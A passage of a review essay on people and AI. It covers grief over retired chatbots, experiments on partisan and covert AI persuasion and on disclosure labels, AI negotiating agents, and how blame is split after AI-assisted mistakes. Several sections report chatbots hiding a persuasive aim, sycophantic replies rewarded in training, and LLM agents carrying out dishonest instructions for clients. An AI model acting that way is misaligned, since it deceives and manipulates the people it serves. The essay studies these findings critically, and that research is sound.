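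Some people protested for practical reasons as well as attachment. Of the 611 posts that fitted any of Lai's categories, about two thirds expressed a bond with GPT-4o and just under a third described depending on it for work or other practical tasks, with some doing both. One creative professional called losing the model without notice a huge blow to business. Some evidence also supported the complaints about quality. Kumar and colleagues also asked teachers, coaches and others who give advice at work to compare replies to people struggling with self-discipline, without telling them where each reply came from. These advisers rated GPT-4o above GPT-5 on almost every quality, although GPT-5 seemed slightly less sycophantic.

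Many users also objected to having no choice. Lai found that posts describing the removal as forced were more likely to mention rights, and concluded that the loss of choice helped turn private grievances into a collective protest. The posts can't establish that the loss of choice had this effect, because people already angry for other reasons might also write about coercion and rights. In response to the protest, OpenAI restored GPT-4o as an option within days, but it retired the model in early 2026, according to The Guardian's *OpenAI retired its most seductive chatbot* (2026).

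These cases count against the idea that people who love an AI become passive. They petitioned, complained, threatened to leave and won concessions. But they were challenging a company's decision about the AI, often in the AI's defence. The same loyalty might make a person more likely to challenge the company and less likely to tell the companion that its advice is wrong.

How people respond to losing an AI companion also depends on what they think they have lost. Lai recounts Banks's study of users of Soulmate, a companion app that shut down. Users who thought their companion could be moved tried to recreate it on another service, while those who felt it belonged to Soulmate mourned it as a death.

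*"Death" of a Chatbot* (2026) argues that such endings will become more common as regulators require companies to protect vulnerable users, and that companies currently give people no closure.

### Is it attachment, and would the tool frame help?

Grief over a lost chatbot looks like attachment, which psychologists define more narrowly than fondness. *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI* (Dolan, 2026) describes a review in *Addictive Behaviors Reports* by a team led by Onour Impram and Attila Szabo. In classic attachment theory, a person wants to stay close to someone, turns to them when distressed, gets enough security from them to explore the world, and suffers when separated from them. Addiction also has strict criteria, such as losing control over a habit, letting it displace other parts of life, or continuing despite harm.

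The review examined 12 studies of robots and chatbots and concluded that the studies do not establish true attachment or a distinct behavioural addiction. In one study, 90% of student Replika users felt moderate to high social support from the app. That shows they valued its company, which is not enough to establish attachment. The review places people's involvement with AI on a wide spectrum and does not assume that warm feelings progress to a disorder.

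This conclusion is only about what the studies prove, and some users may well be attached or addicted. The review is also not exhaustive. The records of its original database search were lost, so the team checked each included study against published records. It covered work from 2010 to 2025, before the *Nature Human Behaviour* analysis of the Replika and GPT-4o changes, which adds evidence of distress at separation, one part of attachment. Researchers would need to follow the same people over time to show whether they also use the AI as a refuge and a secure base.

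Maurich Novelli and colleagues, writing in *JMIR Mental Health*, think there is already enough reason to return to the tool frame. They argue that warm, humanlike design leads people to believe a system cares about them when it can't. It comforts users who confide in it, but it risks nothing and isn't accountable to anyone. Because people tend to prefer replies that validate them, training rewards such replies, and users may then come to expect them. The paper distinguishes the parts of this argument that have direct evidence from those that don't, such as the untested hypothesis that getting used to a companion that never tires or objects makes human relationships feel like harder work.

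They object to AI as a substitute for people who can be held to account, but not to all uses of it in mental health. They see a place for it in journaling, tracking symptoms and teaching people about their condition, and they cite a national randomised trial in which a chatbot fine-tuned by experts reduced depression, anxiety and the risk of eating disorders.

It is less clear that calling AI a "tool" would protect anyone. According to the paper itself, harmful loops can begin in practical conversations, and Fang and colleagues found that non-personal topics were associated with greater dependence among heavy users. Luther and Sarigül's German participants gradually came to see AI more as a tool without any campaign to persuade them. The people who most need protection may be the least likely to accept that description. Limits on what the chatbot says could have more effect than a label,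 but they also have a drawback. Maurich Novelli and colleagues quote a user who said of being turned away by an AI while upset, "it seems like you lost your last chance to talk to people".

Users can also feel a loss when an existing companion is made more businesslike, which they wouldn't if the chatbot had behaved like a tool from the first conversation. OpenAI did something similar in August 2025, and some users felt they had lost a friend.

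## What happens when AI acts as an advocate?

In text conversations, an AI that argues for one side changes people's minds more than expert human persuaders do. Telling people they are talking to an AI makes little difference. Warning them that it may be trying to persuade them roughly halved the effect in political conversations, but a similar warning hardly changed what shoppers chose. Much less is known about AI that bargains on behalf of its users, but they may not notice when it does badly.

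An AI advocate can do three different jobs. A representative acts for the user, for example by negotiating the tenant's settlement or writing her appeal. A partisan argues for someone else, such as a seller, a political campaign or her landlord. A devil's advocate has no client and tests what a person or group already thinks by arguing against it.

### Why an advocate's case needs discounting

The landlord's chatbot would advise the tenant to accept 3,000 whether her claim was worth 2,000 or 4,500, so its advice doesn't help her work out which figure is right. A competent independent advisor would recommend accepting if the claim was worth 2,000 and refusing if it was worth 4,500, so that advisor's recommendation to accept would be evidence for the lower figure.

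The chatbot's arguments may still be worth reading. If ten facts bear on the dispute, five on each side, the chatbot might truthfully list only the five that favour the landlord. The tenant will think her case is hopeless if she takes them for a fair sample, but if she remembers that an advocate selected them, she can accept them and look for the others. Weak arguments from a capable advocate would also give her some evidence that the landlord's case is weak. She therefore has reason to discount the chatbot's conclusion heavily, but the facts it lists less so.

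She needs some of the same caution with her own representative. A letter written to win will make her claim look stronger than it is. That is fine in a letter to the landlord, but she shouldn't use the letter to decide whether to settle.

### AI against expert persuaders

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI with skilled human persuaders. Members of the public discussed a British policy proposal by text with an AI or a human persuader, and rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after. A comparison group chatted about something non-political.

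| Human persuaders | Shift they produced (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The debaters, who included four world champions, had picked the policies themselves, spent about eight paid hours on research and competed for a top prize of £1,000. Many of them later practised against the AI that had beaten them, but the practice did not significantly improve their results.

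Coached debaters were as persuasive as the AI only when the researchers limited it to the debaters' length and speed. Without the limit, the AI wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. The limit cut the AI's checkable claims per conversation from about 37 to 12, so its advantage seems to come mainly from how much material it can supply.

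People could not easily discount the false claims in that material. Their sense that a persuader had lied or made things up was almost unrelated to the share of the persuader's claims that were inaccurate. The total number of claims also predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims.

The AI changed behaviour as well as opinions. In a separate experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Those who had talked to the AI gave 21 pence more on average than the comparison group, and those who had talked to a professional canvasser gave 7 pence more. (Canvassers usually work face to face or by phone, so text may not show them at their best.)

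Among people whom Hackenburg and colleagues contacted again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to detect. Neither had a detectable effect on a new donation.

### Eight weeks of covert argument

Researchers paid people to have those conversations. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) studied the effect of a partisan chatbot in more ordinary use. For the study, 3,160 American voters used a specially built chatbot as a normal assistant for four weeks. For the next eight weeks, some used a version that argued against their view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted the conversation. The others kept the normal version, and some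 of that group had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income at the end.

The covert version moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, and the single open conversation moved it by 0.36. On a proposal to pay everyone $1,500 a month, the covert version produced a shift of about 1 percentage point and the open conversation about 21. The 1-point estimate is uncertain, with an interval from −1.6 to 3.7.

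The two groups received very different amounts of persuasion, so comparing them doesn't test secrecy against openness. Four in ten people with the covert version never had a conversation that mentioned basic income. When the subject did come up, the sentences about it totalled a median of 54 words, compared with 212 in the open conversation. The open conversation was also entirely about basic income, and participants gave their opinions straight after it.

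Another test by Velez and colleagues supports this reading. In an earlier week, they paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot, which had a hidden instruction to present the subject either favourably or in a balanced way. The favourable version moved opinion by 0.17 of a standard deviation, about five times the effect of the covert campaign on basic income. The comparison is rough because the topics differ, but a hidden instruction can evidently have a larger effect when people spend a whole conversation on the subject.

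People who used the covert version rated the chatbot as slightly more biased than the others did and were less willing to recommend it or keep using it, but they trusted it about as much.

### When only the disclosure changes

In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) had 1,500 British adults each discuss one of 60 policies with a chatbot that argued for it. Everyone read that the chatbot came from a campaign promoting the policy, and only the further disclosure differed between groups. One group saw nothing more, another saw a prominent label identifying the content as AI-generated, and a third saw the label plus the chatbot's aim and actual instructions.

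Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points among people who saw no label and 13.1 among those who saw the AI label, but only 6.3 among those who had seen the chatbot's aim and instructions. This last group also argued back more and favoured stronger penalties for the campaign, so they held the organisation behind the chatbot to account.

The AI label probably failed because it gave people no new information. At least 98% of people in every group knew they had been talking to an AI. *Slapping an “AI-generated” label on political messages doesn’t stop people from believing* (Hedrih, 2026) describes an experiment with over 1,500 Americans in which labelling written policy messages as AI-generated also did not make them less persuasive. Since August 2026, the European Union has required chatbot providers to tell users they are dealing with an AI, but on this evidence that rule alone won't lead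 people to discount what a partisan chatbot says.

The instructions that people saw included one to hide the persuasive goal, so people may have been reacting to the attempted concealment as well as to learning which side the chatbot was on. Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, used a milder disclosure in two experiments with 3,208 Americans. They warned some participants that LLMs can be prompted to persuade and may present information selectively. Across the two experiments, warnings cut the change in people's views by about 48%. In the second experiment, also telling some people which side their chatbot would argue for made no significant further difference.

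That result is slightly odd if people discount a source's claims as the tenant should, because knowing which way a source leans should help more than knowing that it might lean. People may instead become more guarded in general after any such warning, which protects them from a partisan but could also make them resist an honest advisor.

*Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026) reports an experiment in which 2,144 Americans talked with ChatGPT about an economic belief that most academic economists reject, such as the idea that tax cuts pay for themselves. ChatGPT argued for the economists' view, with instructions to stay truthful. It changed participants' minds 28% less when they had first read that it was biased against their own political party. These participants also wrote more and contested its arguments more. If the economists are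 right, this resistance left them holding on to more of their mistakes.

Disclosure had much less effect when people were shopping. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026), 2,012 people who often read e-books chose a book to keep from a real catalogue. The researchers had randomly marked one in five of the books as sponsored.

| How people shopped | Chose a sponsored book |
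|---|---|
| Search engine that ranked sponsored books near the top | 22.4% |
| Chatbot that listed sponsored books first | 26.8% |
| Chatbot that promoted sponsored books | 61.2% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% |
| Chatbot that promoted them while hiding its intent | 40.7% |

The drop from 61.2% to 55.5% was not statistically significant. The shoppers may have had little reason to resist, because the sponsored books were chosen at random and so were no worse on average than the rest. A real sponsor might pay to promote something worse. People who had talked to a persuasive chatbot were about as likely as others to keep their book when offered a dollar instead. But after Salvi and colleagues revealed which books were sponsored, the share keeping their book fell by about 5 percentage points in the groups with a persuasive chatbot.

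The chatbot that hid its intent was less persuasive than the one that promoted openly, much as in the basic income experiment. Hiding a sales pitch seems to weaken it. The hidden pitch was also much harder to spot, and only about 15% of the shoppers who used that chatbot reported noticing any bias.

People can therefore discount a partisan AI, but they don't do it reliably. These experiments also can't show whether halving the AI's influence is the right discount, because most of the policies have no agreed correct opinion.

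### Does a devil's advocate help?

People may welcome a devil's advocate, since the most popular advisor in Park and colleagues' dilemma experiment argued against the conclusion that people's own values seemed to favour. The position a devil's advocate argues against may matter a good deal. In *Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil's Advocate* (Chiang, Lu and colleagues, 2024), 120 small groups predicted whether criminal defendants would reoffend, with recommendations from an AI called RiskComp. Some groups also had an LLM that argued against either RiskComp or the group's majority, and that either raised questions at the start or took part throughout the discussion.

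Only the devil's advocate that argued against RiskComp throughout the discussion made groups significantly more accurate than groups without one. The gain was small and barely statistically significant. Arguing against the majority made no clear difference.

Chiang and colleagues reasonably read the gain in accuracy as more appropriate reliance, because on a yes-or-no question a group can only become more accurate by rejecting more of the AI's wrong answers or keeping more of its right ones. But none of the devil's advocates significantly reduced how often groups followed RiskComp when it was wrong. Accuracy also improved mainly in the kinds of case RiskComp had been trained on. The researchers had deliberately left Black defendants with few previous offences out of its training, and it was right about only 37.5% of those in the experiment. The devil's advocates had no clear effect on accuracy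 for these defendants, where they would have been most useful.

The most accurate groups rated their own performance lowest. They also found their teammates' information less precise and useful than groups without a devil's advocate did. An office that judged such a system by staff feedback might well switch it off.

A more recent experiment found a larger benefit, but its LLM did more than act as an advocate. In *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026) asked 138 groups of three to choose the best of three job candidates. Each member held some information that the others lacked, and what each could see pointed to a different candidate, so they had to share it to find the right one. An LLM that did not know the answer summarised the discussion, prompted quiet members, and argued for another candidate when the group seemed to be agreeing too soon. Of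 the groups with the LLM, 56.5% unanimously chose the right candidate, compared with 32.6% of those without it.

Any of the three functions could have produced the improvement. The groups also had no AI recommendation to accept or reject, so the experiment measured whether they made better decisions, not whether they relied on AI appropriately. A devil's advocate may still be more likely to help in this kind of task than in the reoffending task, where everyone already had the same information. Here, an objection can prompt someone to reveal a fact the group needs.

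A more neutral role may work as well for some decisions. *Beyond Recommender* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) compared an AI that recommended an answer with one that analysed the options and one that played devil's advocate. The recommender was not always the most effective, and the analyser could be the better choice when the AI performed poorly.

### When the AI bargains for its user

An advocate must persuade the other side and be loyal to its client, and the client may find its loyalty hard to check. The most closely related experiments are about bargaining.

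In *Choose Your Agent* (Zhu, Thain and colleagues, 2026), 243 people played three trading games in groups of three. They could use a different AI in each game: one that recommended offers (the advisor), one that commented on their own offers, and one that traded for them (the delegate). More people preferred the advisor (44%) than the delegate (19%), which fits the reluctance to let an AI act seen in the advice experiments. But groups did significantly better than groups with no AI only when they had access to the delegate.

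All three games used the same underlying AI. Its offers created more value than people's own, but people with an advisor often changed or ignored them and made worse trades as a result.

The delegate did well for the whole group, and players who traded for themselves gained about 22% when others delegated. But the evidence that it made its own user richer was only suggestive, so the result doesn't show that it was a good advocate. A trade of coloured chips can leave both sides better off, whereas most of what the tenant gains in her dispute comes at the landlord's expense, and she would want to know whether her agent was creating value or giving it away. This question is central to *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), which examines whether agents in supply chains advance their firm's interests or lose money by delaying and accepting bad terms.

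People may not be able to tell when an AI advocate is getting them a worse deal. In *Project Deal* (2026), Anthropic let Claude buy and sell real belongings for 69 of its employees. After a short interview with each person, the agents haggled with no further human involvement and struck 186 deals worth just over $4,000. In parallel versions of the market, some people had a weaker model without knowing it. For the same item, the stronger model got $2.68 more as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer, when the median price was $12. One broken bike sold for $65 with the stronger model and $38 with the weaker one.

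Yet people rated the deals as equally fair whichever model had made them. Of the 28 people who had the weaker model in one version of the market and the stronger one in another, 11 preferred the weaker model's deals. The participants were volunteers trading household goods with colleagues, and they might have looked more closely at a settlement worth thousands. Still, someone who sees only that a bike sold for $38 has no reason to complain, because they don't know about the $65 deal.

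The instructions people gave their agents made less difference than the model the agents ran on. Telling an agent to bargain hard had no significant effect on the prices it got, after Anthropic adjusted for the higher asking prices set by people who gave that instruction. This may not hold in other markets. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* cites work by Imas and colleagues in which results still varied substantially depending on the person an agent represented.

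An obedient representative can also cheat for its client. In *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025), people instructed machine agents on tasks in which cheating paid. They asked for more cheating when they could set a broad goal or train the machine on examples than when they had to spell out what it should do. This held whether or not they had chosen to delegate.

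People may be more comfortable with cheating when they give an agent vague instructions. The tenant might never tell an agent to invent a hospital visit, but she might tell it to get as much as it can and then not ask how it did so.

Köbis and colleagues found that when people gave instructions in ordinary language, they did not always ask machines to cheat more than they asked other people to. But LLMs were far more likely than human agents to carry out fully dishonest instructions. Explicit prohibitions written for the task reduced this, but usually didn't eliminate it. The findings suggest that delegating to a machine weakens a check on the client, because a human agent is more likely to refuse to cheat.

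### Should an AI agent owe its user loyalty?

One proposal is that AI agents should owe their users a duty of loyalty, as lawyers owe their clients. The tenant's agent would have to pursue her aims, keep her lowest acceptable figure secret and take no hidden payment from the landlord. Since software can't pay damages, the duty would in practice fall on the company that provides the agent. It would give her a reason to trust the agent other than how friendly or fluent it sounds.

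The main objection to AI advocates is that the provider has interests of its own. Salvi and colleagues point out that LLMs are expensive to run and that advertising is an attractive way to pay for them. Some companies that once called advertising in chats a last resort are now trying it. A provider might also earn more from a large property firm than from one tenant, or save computing costs by settling quickly. It may also serve both sides at once, as Claude did in Anthropic's market. A law firm in that position would normally have to turn one client away.

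Lawyers have interests of their own too, and the law imposes a duty of loyalty on them partly for that reason. So a conflict of interest is as much a reason to impose the duty as a reason not to. Enforcement is the harder problem, because a duty that relies on complaints will do little if people don't notice a hidden sales pitch or a poor deal.

Audits could help detect agents that favor someone other than their user. Velez and colleagues note that covert persuasion has to appear in what a chatbot writes, so outsiders can look for it. An auditor could give an agent the same dispute many times, changing only whether the landlord is one of the provider's advertisers, and compare the settlements. This would catch a systematic bias even if no single tenant could detect it. It would not help someone whose agent serves their interests but negotiates poorly, like the people whose belongings sold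 for less in Anthropic's market.

Loyalty would also need limits. A lawyer must fight for a client but may not lie to the court, and the experiments on cheating suggest that an AI agent needs a similar rule. The tenant's agent should press for 4,000 if that is what she wants, but it should refuse to invent the hospital visit.

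## Who is blamed when a decision made with AI goes wrong?

People usually give an AI some of the blame for a mishap, but less than they would give a human colleague in its place. A person who works with an AI can therefore be blamed less than someone who works alone, but more than someone who works with a human colleague. Nearly all the evidence comes from people judging imagined mishaps. In the one experiment below where participants could fine someone real money, the fines did not depend on whether that person had received advice from an AI or a human.

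Suppose the tenant takes her dispute to a housing charity, where a caseworker assesses claims with an AI. They value hers at 4,500, she turns down the landlord's offer of 3,000, and the tribunal awards her 2,000. She might blame the caseworker, the AI, the charity that bought it or the company that built it.

### Mind and control

According to the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit, an agent is morally responsible only if it faces a choice that matters morally, can judge the options, and has enough control to choose between them. *Beyond Personhood* (Dai, 2024) applies these conditions to AI and argues that it does not meet the third, because a system that can represent complex moral judgments may still be unable to act on them.

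Ordinary people may care about the same things without having read any philosophy, and whom they blame then depends on which matters most to them. If they care most about whether the AI has a mind, one that seems to plan and to know right from wrong can seem partly to blame, which leaves less blame for the caseworker. If they care most about control, they blame the caseworker more, because she could have acted differently from how she did, while an AI that only does what its makers trained it to do had no such choice, however clever it seems.

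Giving the AI a name and a personality would shield the caseworker from blame if blame depends on how much of a mind the AI seems to have. If blame depends on control instead, only giving the AI real authority would shield the caseworker.

### Nobody to blame, or the wrong person

In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias described a "responsibility gap" that arises when machines learn for themselves. Their makers and users may be unable to predict or control what the machines do, which normally excuses people from blame, and the machines can't be held responsible either. The caseworker can't see how the AI arrived at 4,500 and its developers have never heard of the tenant, so perhaps nobody deserves the blame.

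*Instrumental Robots* explains that philosophers who accept that AI can't be responsible have to find a connection between its actions and a person that makes the person responsible. It discusses a proposal by Sven Nyholm, who thinks current AI acts under human supervision. On that view, the caseworker and the AI act together, and we would look to the theory of how people share responsibility for joint actions to decide who is responsible.

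Others think the gap is exaggerated. *The Conflict Between People's Urge to Punish AI and Legal Systems* (Lima, Cha and colleagues, 2021) describes two such arguments. Deborah Johnson argues that gaps will arise only if designers choose to let them. Henrik Sætra argues that people who deploy a system they neither understand nor control are responsible because they chose to deploy it. Sætra's argument applies well to the charity but less well to the caseworker, who probably had no say in which software she uses.

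A person who barely controlled an automated system may still be blamed when it fails. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) compares this person to the part of a car that crumples in a crash. The car's crumple zone protects the driver, whereas a person who absorbs the blame protects the system.

Elish's main example is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level, so the operators inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. They concluded there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Within two weeks, the Los Angeles Times ran a front-page headline blaming the accident mainly on human error.

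Elish accepts that the operators made the accident worse, but she criticizes the coverage for concentrating on them. It passed over the control room's designers and the managers who had cut corners on testing valves and ignored a filter that kept clogging. She makes a similar case about the pilots of Air France Flight 447, a highly automated plane that crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board.

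A couple of famous accidents can't show how often this happens. The idea applies only when a person gets most of the blame despite having had little control, but experiments have mostly measured how people divide blame, without varying how much control the human had.

### Does wording move the blame?

In 2018 the auction house Christie's sold *Edmond de Belamy*, a portrait generated by an algorithm, for $432,500. All the money went to Obvious, the Paris art collective that had selected and printed the image, and none to Robbie Barrat, a 19-year-old whose code Obvious had apparently reused. Obvious had told reporters that an artificial intelligence "managed to create art".

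*Who Gets Credit for AI-Generated Art?* (Epstein, Levine and colleagues, 2020) tested whether describing an AI as a tool or as a humanlike artist affects who gets the credit. Participants who read about a humanlike AI artist gave more responsibility to the AI and to the technologist who had created the learning algorithm, and less to the human artist, than those who read about an AI that the artist used as a tool. When participants divided a large award or fine among the humans involved, those who read about the AI artist gave a smaller share to the human artist and a larger share to the technologist.

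This is the reverse of a crumple zone, because participants who read the humanlike description held the person nearest the work less responsible and the developer more responsible. Whichever description they read, participants still held the human artist the most responsible of the people involved. But the two descriptions differed in more than wording. If an AI is the artist, its human partner presumably did less of the work, so it is sensible to give that person less credit.

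In *Agentive linguistic framing affects responsibility assignments toward AIs and their creators*, Petersen and Almor (2025) kept the events the same and changed the grammar. The 122 students in the study read about "Dr. A.I.", a language model whose advice put several people in hospital and killed one. In one version, "Dr. A.I. made an error when it recommended a dangerous home cure". In the other, Dr. A.I. was described only as generating a recommendation, and the company was the subject of more sentences.

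Students rated the AI's responsibility on a scale from 1 to 100, giving it an average of 50 when the sentences made it the agent and 49 when they made it an instrument. Students with little experience of AI did hold it more responsible when it was the agent, but this effect was only modestly significant (p = 0.032) and came from one story read by a small sample. Petersen and Almor also report that the agent version reduced the company's responsibility, but this result is hard to rely on because the company's raw average was slightly higher in that version (72 against 69).

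Students' experience with AI seemed to matter more than grammar. The quarter with the least experience gave AI 60 on average, and the quarter with the most gave it 34. Experienced users may be less inclined to see a mind in the software, or they may know more about who makes it.

A larger study, *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, June 2026), also found little effect of wording. Participants read seven or eight pages of articles about either LLMs or recommendation systems, edited to use humanlike language or to avoid it. Before and after reading, they ranked the user, the developer or deployer, and the AI system by how responsible each was for various harms, such as a customer finding a restaurant closed after its chatbot gave the wrong opening hours.

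Hou and colleagues used Bayes factors, which compare how well the results fit an effect with how well they fit no effect, and so can give evidence that an effect is absent. Across both technologies, the evidence favoured no effect of humanlike language on any of the three rankings. For LLMs alone it favoured no effect on the developer's ranking but was inconclusive for the user and the AI. Another 97 people read articles warning of catastrophe from AI. They came away thinking worse of its impact on society, but their rankings of users and developers hardly moved. (In all, the study analysed 815 people.)

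Ranking can miss changes in blame, because a person can shift a good deal of it from the developer to the AI without changing their order. Participants also read about AI in general and then judged separate incidents, whereas a newspaper report that says "the AI denied her claim" uses the wording to describe the incident itself, as Petersen and Almor's story did. Still, these results give little reason to think that a company can avoid blame by choosing verbs that make its AI sound more active. Epstein and colleagues found a clearer effect when they changed the part the AI played.

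### A tool that shares the blame

People can call an AI a tool and still hold it partly responsible. Longin, Bahrami and Deroy (2023), in *Intelligence brings responsibility*, asked 940 people to judge a driver whose car had a system that warned of danger. For 746 people, the system was an AI assistant that gave warnings by speaking or by vibrating the steering wheel. The assistant was either active or inactive, and the driver either crashed or avoided the crash. The other 194 read only about crashes, in a car whose warning system had no AI.

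Participants rated how responsible the driver and the system were on a scale from −100 to 100. These are the changes when the system was active instead of inactive:

| System and outcome | Change in driver's rating | Change in system's rating |
|---|---|---|
| AI, crash | −28 | +47 |
| AI, crash avoided | −43 | +137 |
| No AI, crash | −17 | −14 |

Longin and colleagues treat the changes for the system without AI as no effect, since neither was statistically significant in their main analysis. The contrast between the two systems is large. Participants assigned responsibility for a crash to an active AI assistant but not to an active mechanical one, though they firmly described both as tools. The effect on the driver's responsibility is less clear, because a drop of 28 points isn't very different from a drop of 17. The experiment is therefore better evidence that people blame AI assistants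 than that having one reduces the driver's blame.

After a crash, people still rated the driver much more responsible than the AI, by 68 points. When the driver avoided the crash, they rated the two about equally responsible. Bahrami suggests in Neuroscience News' *Who's to Blame?* that people relax their standards when no harm has occurred, which makes it easier to credit a machine than to blame one. Another, simpler explanation may be that a warning can help prevent a crash but rarely helps cause one.

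Whether the assistant spoke or vibrated made no difference to how much people blamed it. If they blamed the AI because they sensed a mind in it, they should have blamed the talking version more. However, a short spoken warning gives little sign of a mind.

### When an AI takes a colleague's place

People hold a human more responsible for a mistake made with an AI than for one made with a human colleague, a different comparison from that between an AI and a mechanical warning system. Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*, ran four experiments with 1,801 people, set in the lending department of a bank. Participants read that an employee was processing loan applications with either an AI system or a human colleague. Some imagined being that employee, and others read about someone else. They then read that an investigation had found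 a mistake by the team, with no indication of which member was at fault.

Participants divided the responsibility on a slider from 0 (all the partner's) to 100 (all the employee's).

| Experiment | Mistake | Employee | Score with AI partner | Score with human partner | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Discriminatory lending | The participant | 47.8 | 40.8 | 7.0 |
| 2 | Falsified financial information | Someone else | 64.6 | 51.4 | 13.2 |
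| 2 | Wrong file numbers | Someone else | 65.0 | 53.8 | 11.1 |
| 3 | Loans that clients couldn't repay | The participant | 58.9 | 48.5 | 10.4 |
| 4 | Discriminatory lending | Someone else | 64.1 | 55.1 | 9.0 |
| 4 | Discriminatory lending | The participant | 55.6 | 45.3 | 10.3 |

(For the falsified information, the paper's overview gives 65.6 with an AI partner, but 64.6 fits its other statistics.)

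People gave the employee about 10 points more blame when the partner was an AI than when it was a human. It didn't matter whether the mistake was falsifying clients' finances or mixing up file numbers, which only made another team work overtime. The effect also held when people judged themselves. In the fourth experiment, they gave themselves 8 to 10 points less blame than they gave an employee called Jo, but this reduction was about the same with an AI partner as with a human one.

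People still assigned the AI between about a third and slightly over half of the responsibility. They also disagreed more about the AI's share than about a human partner's. In the case of the falsified information, scores varied about twice as much when the partner was an AI. When the partner was human, most people seem to have split responsibility about evenly.

Nyilasy and colleagues attribute the shift to perceived autonomy, meaning how free someone seems to act independently. In the second experiment, participants also used sliders to rate which team member had more autonomy, and they leaned toward the human much more when the partner was an AI. Statistically, this difference accounted for 5.3 of the 12.2 points by which an AI partner raised the responsibility assigned to the employee. The other 6.8 points were unexplained.

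Two other explanations had less support. One was that people owned up to mistakes because an AI partner made them feel replaceable and they wanted to show their worth. But in the third experiment, an AI partner didn't make participants feel significantly more threatened, and those who did feel threatened took less responsibility. The other was that people assigned less responsibility to the AI because they saw less of a mind in it. In the fourth experiment, participants did rate the AI lower than the colleague on mental abilities such as telling right from wrong, understanding feelings and making plans, but these ratings did not predict how they divided the responsibility.

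The comparison between autonomy and mind was not quite fair. The autonomy sliders came straight after the responsibility sliders and ran between the same two partners, so people who had just put the blame on the human may have moved the autonomy sliders toward the human too. The questions about mind concerned only the partner and used a different scale. No experiment tested both explanations together, and the researchers measured how much autonomy people saw in the AI instead of varying it.

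None of the four studies was preregistered, so the researchers had not publicly committed to their hypotheses and analyses beforehand, which leaves more room for chance findings. The basic effect is fairly unlikely to be a chance finding because it appeared in all four experiments, with strong statistical support in three, but the explanation based on autonomy relies on only one experiment.

Participants in Nyilasy and colleagues' study also couldn't blame the bank or the company that built the AI, so anyone who thought the developer was at fault had no good way to show that on the slider. Petersen and Almor's students could blame the company, and they held it more responsible (71 on average) than the AI (49) or the patients who took the advice (42). Nyilasy and colleagues' results therefore describe how people divide blame within a team, and a real bank might get most of the blame.

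### Do people punish what they condemn?

People can say that someone is responsible without giving anything up. *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?* (Leib, Köbis and Soraperra, 2025) let them give up their own points to punish a decision-maker. Decision-makers chose between keeping 100 points, worth £4, and keeping 60 while 40 went to a climate charity. Some had first read advice from GPT-4 or a person recommending either the selfish or the generous choice. 633 Americans then judged these decisions and could spend up to 20 points on punishment, with each point spent taking 3 from the decision-maker.

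| What the selfish decision-maker had read | Average points spent on punishment |
|---|---|
| No advice | 5.41 |
| Selfish advice from a human | 4.35 |
| Selfish advice from an AI | 4.33 |
| Generous advice from a human | 6.21 |
| Generous advice from an AI | 6.03 |

Selfish advice partly excused decision-makers, and ignoring generous advice increased the blame. Whether the advice came from an AI or a human made no detectable difference. The study was preregistered and precise enough to make a difference of more than about half a point unlikely. Having read selfish advice reduced a decision-maker's loss by only about 3 points, or 13 pence.

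When people rated responsibility, though, they assigned 2 to 3 points in 100 less to an AI advisor than to a human one if the decision-maker had followed the advice. This effect is in the same direction as in the lending experiments but much weaker, and Leib and colleagues had not planned the analysis in advance. The rating scale made people divide responsibility between the decision-maker and the advisor, whereas they could punish only the decision-maker, so they may have thought less about the advisor when deciding whether to pay to punish. Alternatively, a gap of 2 points may be too small to affect what people will pay.

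The participants had also read that the AI worked by predicting the next word, like predictive text on a phone. This description makes an LLM sound about as mindless as possible, yet the AI's advice excused people as much as a human's did. If the AI's advice had persuaded the caseworker to use the wrong figure, she might hope for similar leniency, but she probably shouldn't expect much.

### The wish to punish the AI itself

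Some people also want to punish the machine. Lima and colleagues asked 3,315 Americans about a harmful act in medicine or war by an AI program, a robot or a human, and confirmed the findings with a demographically representative sample of 244. On a scale from 0 to 3, the wish to punish averaged 1.4 for the machines and 2.4 for humans. Yet participants thought the machines were barely aware of what they were doing (0.5, compared with 1.9 for humans).

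On average, they also doubted that punishment would deter the machine or give it what it deserved. They opposed letting machines own assets, which a machine would need in order to pay compensation. They did think that an AI could learn from its mistakes, so by "punishment" they might have meant something like retraining. But those who believed most strongly that an AI could learn were no keener on punishing it.

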